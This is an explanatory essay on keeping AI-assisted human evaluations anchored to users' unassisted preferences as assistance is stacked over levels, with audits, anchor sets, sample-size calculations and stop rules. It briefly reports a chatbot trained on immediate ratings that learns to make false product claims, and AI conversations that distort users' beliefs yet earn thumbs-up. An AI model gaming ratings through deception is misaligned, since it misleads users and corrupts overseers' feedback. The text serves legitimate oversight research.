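A developer who only counts changed verdicts may be unable to tell error accumulation from target drift over a few levels. Suppose that, across many pairs of novels, the weight on pace at which the reader would switch from the slower novel to the faster one is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each level raises her weight on pace by 0.05, it changes 5% of her verdicts. After three levels, unchecked drift has changed 15% of them, compared with about 14% for independent errors at the same rate per level.

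As with the nurse's changed verdicts, the direction of the changes would be much more informative, since drift in this model only moves verdicts to the faster novel. The developer would also have to check the notes against the books, because a consistent direction might instead come from assistants all making the same factual mistake about slow novels.

Each new level of assistance should be compared with the first level instead of the previous one. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposal for monitoring self-improving systems, measures each new model's drift from the initial model so that small or erratic changes between rounds can't hide the total. An agent that has learned to write better novels will also have moved away from the initial model, so this distance isn't bad in itself. For evaluation, it matters more how far the reader's verdicts have moved from those she gave at the start.

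The developer also has to separate changes in the agent from changes in the evaluation. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends keeping earlier versions of a system and scoring them again with different versions of the evaluator. For the novels, the developer would save some books by an early agent and have comparable readers judge both old and new books, with either the old or the new notes. Suppose these are the shares of novels they would recommend:

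| | With level-2 notes | With level-4 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Novels by agent A2 | 50% | 35% |
| Novels by agent A4 | 55% | 70% |

The results rise from 50% to 70% when each agent is evaluated with the notes from its own level, but most of this apparent progress depends on the change in notes. With the level-2 notes, the improvement is only 5 points. The level-4 notes make the old books look worse and the new books look better. A developer who looked only at each agent's results with its own level's notes might conclude that the novels had become much better.

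The level-4 notes may have revealed plot holes in the old books, or they may have led readers to penalize slow chapters. To find out, the developer could give readers the newly discovered facts in plain language, without the rest of the notes. If the old books fall to 35% again, the facts are probably responsible. If the books stay near 50%, the way the notes present and weigh those facts has probably changed the standard.

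A changed standard can be legitimate, because the reader may tire of slow novels after finishing three. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that evaluators must distinguish authorized changes in human goals from unauthorized drift, and that standards must be testable independently of the rule under revision. The developer therefore can't rely on the level-4 assistant's account of what the reader now wants, and someone has to ask her, preferably before she reads the assistant's notes.

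## Keeping assisted feedback tied to what users want without assistance

Suppose the reader prefers novel a before she sees any notes, and novel b after she reads the level-4 notes. The developer can't simply rely on her first verdict, because assistance is meant for outputs that people judge poorly alone. Her unassisted judgment is the best record of what she wanted, but it can be poor at identifying which novel provides it. The developer needs a way to rely on her unassisted judgment where it is good and let the assistant correct it elsewhere.

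### What can still serve as an anchor

One option is to test the notes on easier items. Someone who can't judge a 150,000-word novel alone can judge a short story, so the developer can check whether the notes change her choices between stories. Any change would be suspect, because she had little need of help. Even if her choices stay the same, the notes could still distort her choices between novels, because a short story has no slow middle whose purpose becomes clear 300 pages later.

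The developer can also use the aspects of a difficult item that she can judge alone. After reading ten pages, she can tell whether she likes the narrator, though not whether the plot holds together. Jain and colleagues similarly argue for keeping humans involved because people are by definition more accurate than AI systems about their own preferences. This is true of preferences people already have, but it doesn't help much if she had no view about pace until she read the notes.

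Aims that a user states beforehand are easy to collect and compare with her later verdicts, though they will be incomplete. "A book to get lost in" is a useful reference point even if she can't say which novel fits it. Later outcomes, such as whether she finished the novel, can also help, but they take longer to observe.

Developers can build several procedures on these anchors. They are all untested as protection against target drift, because none of the studies below followed a user's standard through several levels of assistance. Most of the evidence comes from single assistants and from tasks with a correct answer.

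### Recording a verdict before the notes appear

The reader first judges the pair on her own and writes down her reasons and confidence. She can also say that she can't tell. The software saves these answers, shows the notes, and prompts her for a second verdict. This requires one extra judgment per item, but it preserves her original opinion and may make her less likely to defer to the assistant.

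*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar procedure on 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw an AI system's predictions immediately, and eight had to record a provisional diagnosis first. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

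The researchers also looked separately at the findings on which they expected experts to agree most. When the AI was wrong about one of these, radiologists who had recorded a diagnosis first were right 66% of the time, compared with 62% for those who had not. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. Recording a diagnosis first seems to have reduced the harm from bad advice and the benefit of good advice. Both differences are uncertain because there were only 19 participants. The two groups averaged a little over three minutes per image, so the extra step took little time.

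People still defer to an AI after recording their own answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four hard questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants recorded a guess and then questioned a language model that had answered three of the four correctly. On average, the probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. Their final accuracy was 71%, lower than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's answer.

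The option to say "I can't tell" matters because assistance can discourage people from using it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that when people could decline to answer, those who could consult an AI were less willing to withhold judgment than those who couldn't, even when the advice was wrong. If the reader has no opinion before the notes and a firm one afterwards, she may have learned something about the novels or formed a new preference. A developer who asks her only after she has read the notes won't know that she started without an opinion.

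### Anchor sets and random audits

An anchor set consists of items that have trusted unassisted judgments and that the developer keeps out of training. The developer mixes these items with ordinary ones, and people judge them with assistance without knowing which items are from the anchor set. The developer can then detect changes in assisted judging by checking whether the assisted verdicts move away from the trusted ones over time.

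Schools have used this approach for years. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes how test companies mix answers that experts have already scored with unscored ones. Scorers who disagree with the experts too often may have to retrain or may lose the job.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses human labels in a similar way to build training data for reward models. When its AI labelers judge a comparison, they see similar ones that humans have already judged, and after each round the researchers check the process against a separate set of human labels. This is good evidence that an anchor set is practical at scale, but the researchers were checking the AI labelers, not whether assistance had changed what people wanted.

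Most of the effort goes into getting trustworthy judgments. At 20 hours a pair, reading 50 pairs of novels would take 1,000 hours. The set also becomes outdated, because novels by an early agent won't contain the tricks that a later agent has learned. And if the judgments come from labelers who don't know about the nurse's mortgage, the set will keep the assistant tied to their guesses about her.

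Random audits solve the problem of outdated items. At every level, the developer draws a random sample of the current items and has comparable people judge them without assistance. NAEP, the national school assessment in the United States, has a second scorer check 5% of answers in its large state samples and 25% in its smaller national ones. It also uses answers from earlier years to compare scoring over time, so it has the advantages of both an audit and an anchor set.

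Auditors have to work without AI assistance. In the labeling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, people working alone applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of 200 quotes about vaccine decisions, while people who saw GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19. If a second group with the same suggestions had audited those labels, they would probably have confirmed the higher figure, and an analyst could have concluded that data mattered to this community far more than people working alone had found.

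Audits become less informative as outputs get harder to evaluate. Assisted and unassisted verdicts may disagree more at level 4 only because people working alone have started to guess. The developer can check for this by having some people repeat their unassisted judgments at each level. If people also become less consistent with their own earlier judgments, the difficulty of the task probably explains at least part of the increased disagreement.

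### Opposed assistants and the original material

The developer can try to prevent one assistant from dominating, rather than comparing verdicts afterwards. One way is to show notes from two assistants with opposed emphases, such as one that favors pace and one that favors immersion. This guards against one-sided selection but requires more reading.

Recchia and colleagues tested something close to this by giving half their participants AI-written arguments for both possible answers. These participants moved less towards the model's own answer and were more accurate when it was wrong. Overall, they were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other half, but the planned test showed no reliable benefit. Their final probability estimates were also slightly worse on a standard measure of accuracy.

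Jain and colleagues got an even weaker result with their fact-checking assistant. In one version, raters saw two full analyses, one arguing that a sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. Seeing both didn't help raters when the AI's usual verdict was right or hurt them when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that raters may have ignored both analyses.

Opposing advice can also make people too skeptical. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports three experiments in which a second opinion either always accompanied the AI's recommendation or was available on request. When it always appeared, people followed bad advice less often but also ignored good advice more often. Letting them request a second opinion from another person kept them from ignoring more good advice in some cases. For the novels, readers could therefore press a button to see the opposing notes, although a reader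 who doesn't suspect an omission has little reason to press it.

Access to the original material has better support. Each note about a novel would link to the relevant passage, with a few pages around it, so that the reader could form her own view. The most successful version of Jain and colleagues' assistant worked roughly like this, showing search results and quotations but no conclusion. The results for the sentences the AI was least sure about were:

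| | AI's own verdict was right | AI's own verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Raters working alone | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Raters shown search results and quotations | 79.3% correct | 64.0% correct |

The improvement on the right is small enough to be chance, but there was no sign that the quotations misled anyone. With the AI's reasoning and verdict also shown, raters were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. This is a decent argument for showing evidence before conclusions, although the quotations stopped helping once raters had more practice.

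The assistant still chooses which passages to show. A developer could let the reader search the whole book, but people often search for support for what they already believe. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

### Judging again after the outcome

Delayed re-judgment means asking the reader about the same pair some weeks later, without the notes. It requires another judgment and guards against influence that wears off, but not against a lasting preference that the notes created.

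The delay is more useful if she has learned something in the meantime. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this with shopping chatbots. People who rate a chatbot at the end of a conversation are partly rating what they expect to happen next, and the chatbot has influenced those expectations. In simplified form:

- **Immediate rating:** expected benefit, given what the user believes after the conversation.
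- **Hindsight rating:** expected benefit, given a prediction of the outcome that doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot falsely claims that a cheap one has it. The false claim earns a high immediate rating, so training encourages more false claims. With hindsight, the evaluator gives a rating only after learning that the television lacks 8K resolution, so the false claim no longer earns a high rating.

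Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate them. They trained one chatbot on immediate feedback and another on feedback given after simulated outcomes, then tested both on 200 people in a pretend store:

| Feedback used in training | Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
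| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Before people knew the outcome, their ratings barely showed that one chatbot was much worse. This is strong evidence that later ratings can reveal problems that immediate ratings don't.

This work is weaker evidence about preferences. An AI system replaced the human evaluators during training, and the researchers told participants in the human study what they needed. The chatbot could not have changed whether a participant needed 8K resolution, so the method corrected false beliefs about a product. To apply it to novels, the developer would need a simulator that predicts whether the reader will be glad of her choice in a month. If the simulator had learned her taste from verdicts she gave with assistance, it would predict that she'd be happy with whatever the notes had taught her to choose.

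Following up with real end users avoids that circularity, and it is the only procedure here that involves the nurse again. The developer could ask her two months later whether she used the advice and whether it suited her circumstances. But contacting people takes effort, many won't reply, and the developer has to protect their privacy.

Her answer could still be misleading. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual.

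Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, often to partners or relatives, and regretted it almost at once, with phrases such as "it wasn't me". But most of those who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them expressed no regret. Asking users a follow-up question would therefore probably reveal the unwanted messages but not the false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, so a developer who asked people later might find more of it.

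### Giving anchor labels more weight

All of these procedures produce some labels that the developer trusts more than the rest. The simplest way to use them in training is to count each one several times. Suppose 70% of unassisted readers choose the slower novel in a certain kind of pair, compared with 40% of assisted readers. The developer has 1,000 unassisted labels and 20,000 assisted ones. If each unassisted label counts w times, the reward model learns that the slower novel wins with probability:

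(w × 1,000 × 0.70 + 20,000 × 0.40) / (w × 1,000 + 20,000)

With w = 1, this is about 41%, so the reward model scores the faster novel higher. With w = 10, it is 50%. With w = 20, it is 55%, so the slower novel scores higher. The developer's choice of w determines which novel the writing agent learns to imitate, even though neither group of readers has changed its preferences.

Heavy weights also make random mistakes more influential. With w = 20, these 21,000 labels carry about as much information as 3,800 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula for weighted samples. Any compromise value describes a mixture of two groups, which may not match what anyone wants.

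Researchers have developed more careful ways to combine good labels with cheap ones. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) trains reward models on mixtures such as 45,000 human labels and 110,000 labels from an AI judge that matched the human label 68% of the time. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates which labels in a large non-expert set pull a reward model away from the judgments in a small expert set. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, 2025) combines expert and cheap labels so that the overall error is small with high probability.

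These methods could help a developer a lot if the anchor labels are right. They generally treat the expensive labels as the truth and the cheap ones as noisy copies. With assisted evaluation, the cheaper, assisted label may be the correct one, because the assistant may have found the contradiction in chapter 30. A method that moves every label towards the unassisted verdict would remove the assistant's corrections along with its distortions.

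### How many items an audit needs

Suppose the developer measures how often an assisted verdict matches another person's unassisted verdict on the same pair. Agreement is 80% at level 2, the first level with an assistant, and the developer wants to know if it has fallen to 75% by level 4. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size. The number of items they need at each level is:

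n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.75)² ≈ 1,090

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. A smaller audit, with 200 items per level, would have only about a 22% chance of detecting the fall. Detecting a fall to 70% would take about 290 items per level, while detecting a fall to 78% would take about 6,500.

The calculation assumes independent items. If each labeler judges 20 items and results from the same labeler have a correlation of 0.05, the developer needs nearly twice as many items, or about 2,130. Repeated testing also increases the number needed, because five comparisons with level 2, each at the 5% significance level, could produce at least one false alarm about 23% of the time. Using a 1% significance level for each comparison would keep that risk to about 5% but require roughly 1,620 independent items.

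At 20 hours a pair, auditing 1,090 pairs of novels would take 21,800 hours for each level, which is more than OpenAI's entire labeling effort for InstructGPT. Auditing the same number of short story pairs, at half an hour each, would take 545 hours. A sensible compromise is to run the full audit on stories and add a few dozen pairs of novels. So few novels would reveal only very large changes, so the developer would have to admit that subtler drift on long books could go undetected.

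The sample also has to be comparable between levels. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) shows that agreement rates can mislead when researchers rescore a sample that doesn't represent all the answers. For example, if agreement is 85% on easy pairs, which make up four fifths of the total, and 60% on close calls, overall agreement is 80%. If the level-4 audit contains equal numbers of each, overall agreement will be 72.5%, even though agreement on each type hasn't changed. Reweighting the results restores the 80% figure, but the usual margins of error may no longer apply.

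### Continuing, revising or stopping

The developer should decide how large a fall would matter before it sees the results. NCES, the agency responsible for the United States' school assessment, wants agreement with earlier scoring to stay within 8 percent of the previous figure for items with short scoring scales and within 10 percent for items with longer ones. Low reliability prompts an investigation. A developer could also set a fixed tolerance, but should measure it from level 2 instead of the previous level.

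Suppose the tolerance is 3 points, and the audit finds 80% agreement at level 2 and 75% at level 4. With 1,090 items at each level, the true fall is probably between 1.5 and 8.5 points. That is enough to pause and look for the cause, but it doesn't by itself show that the assistant has become worse.

To find the cause, the developer gives the disputed pairs to reviewers who have plenty of time and the original texts, and who don't know which verdict was assisted. The reviewers sort the disagreements by reason. The following invented results all produce the same fall from 80% to 75%:

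| Disagreements per 100 audited items | Level 2 | Level 4 with better facts | Level 4 with worse facts | Level 4 with new priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The notes corrected a factual mistake | 10 | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| The notes caused a factual mistake | 4 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| People had the same facts but weighed them differently | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| **Total** | **20** | **25** | **25** | **25** |

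If the level-4 notes mainly corrected more mistakes, the developer should continue. Agreement fell because the assistant improved on what people could see alone.

If the notes caused more mistakes, the developer should revise the assistant, test whether people can tell its valid critiques from its invalid ones, and run the audit again on new items. Agents trained on the faulty verdicts may also need retraining.

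New priorities are harder to handle. The developer should compare the assisted verdicts with the aims users wrote down beforehand, and ask some of those users whether they accept the change. If they do, the developer can update the standard and record who approved it. If they don't, the developer can rewrite the notes to give the same facts with less emphasis on pace.

The developer should stop adding levels if one or two revisions don't bring the results back within tolerance, or if the share of disputes that reviewers can't settle, even with the original material, keeps growing. In the second case, there is nothing left to check the assistant against. After stopping, the developer can keep using assistance from the last level that passed for as long as audits support it, though this means less capable agents.

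This proposed rule draws on test-scoring practice and ordinary statistics, and none of the studies above tested a similar rule on recursive evaluation. The number of revisions and the 3-point tolerance are judgment calls, and a developer training a system to write novels could reasonably accept more drift than one training a system to review medical software.

### When the anchor preserves a mistake

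Evaluators who stick too closely to their unassisted judgment can lose the benefit of what the assistant found. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who recorded a provisional diagnosis changed only 70 of 10,560 judgments after seeing the AI's predictions. They revised about 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's. The AI was right 94% of the time and the radiologists 90%, so they probably kept many mistakes they could have corrected.

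Other research has similar findings. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarizes earlier studies in which deciding first made people less likely to follow bad advice, but also made experts less likely to use advice that was more accurate than they were. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which 27 people initially disagreed with an AI. Each additional point of a person's confidence, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58, so someone with a 50% chance of switching at one level would have about a 37% chance at the next. The analysis was exploratory and small, but it adjusted for whether each answer was correct, so the result wasn't just due to confident people being right more often.

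The influence of the first judgment also depends on working conditions. Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gave their own initial estimates slightly more weight than the AI's, but time pressure increased the AI's influence. The same recording procedure could therefore make an unhurried reader stubborn but do little for a rushed one.

The damage can spread further in training. Suppose unassisted readers often miss contradictions between distant chapters, and the developer penalizes the assistant whenever its notes change people's first verdicts. The assistant will learn to stop mentioning such contradictions. The writing agent will then have no reason to avoid them, so the novels will get worse while agreement with the anchor set rises.

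A target of 100% agreement is therefore a mistake. Unassisted readers might pick the novel they would want after full inspection only 80% of the time. An assistant that always led them to that novel would then agree with their unassisted choices only 80% of the time. If harder novels reduced the readers' success rate to 75%, their agreement with this perfect assistant would also fall to 75%.

The developer can reduce the problem by letting evidence change the anchor. When an assistant reports a contradiction in a novel from the anchor set, a reviewer checks the two passages. If the contradiction is real, the reader sees both passages and the aims she wrote down at the start, but not the rest of the notes, and compares the two novels again. It may also help to have a new reader with similar aims compare them, since she has no earlier verdict to defend. The developer keeps the old verdict on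 file and uses the new one as the anchor. If the original reader still prefers novel a after seeing that a character who died earlier reappears in chapter 30, the anchor should stay the same.
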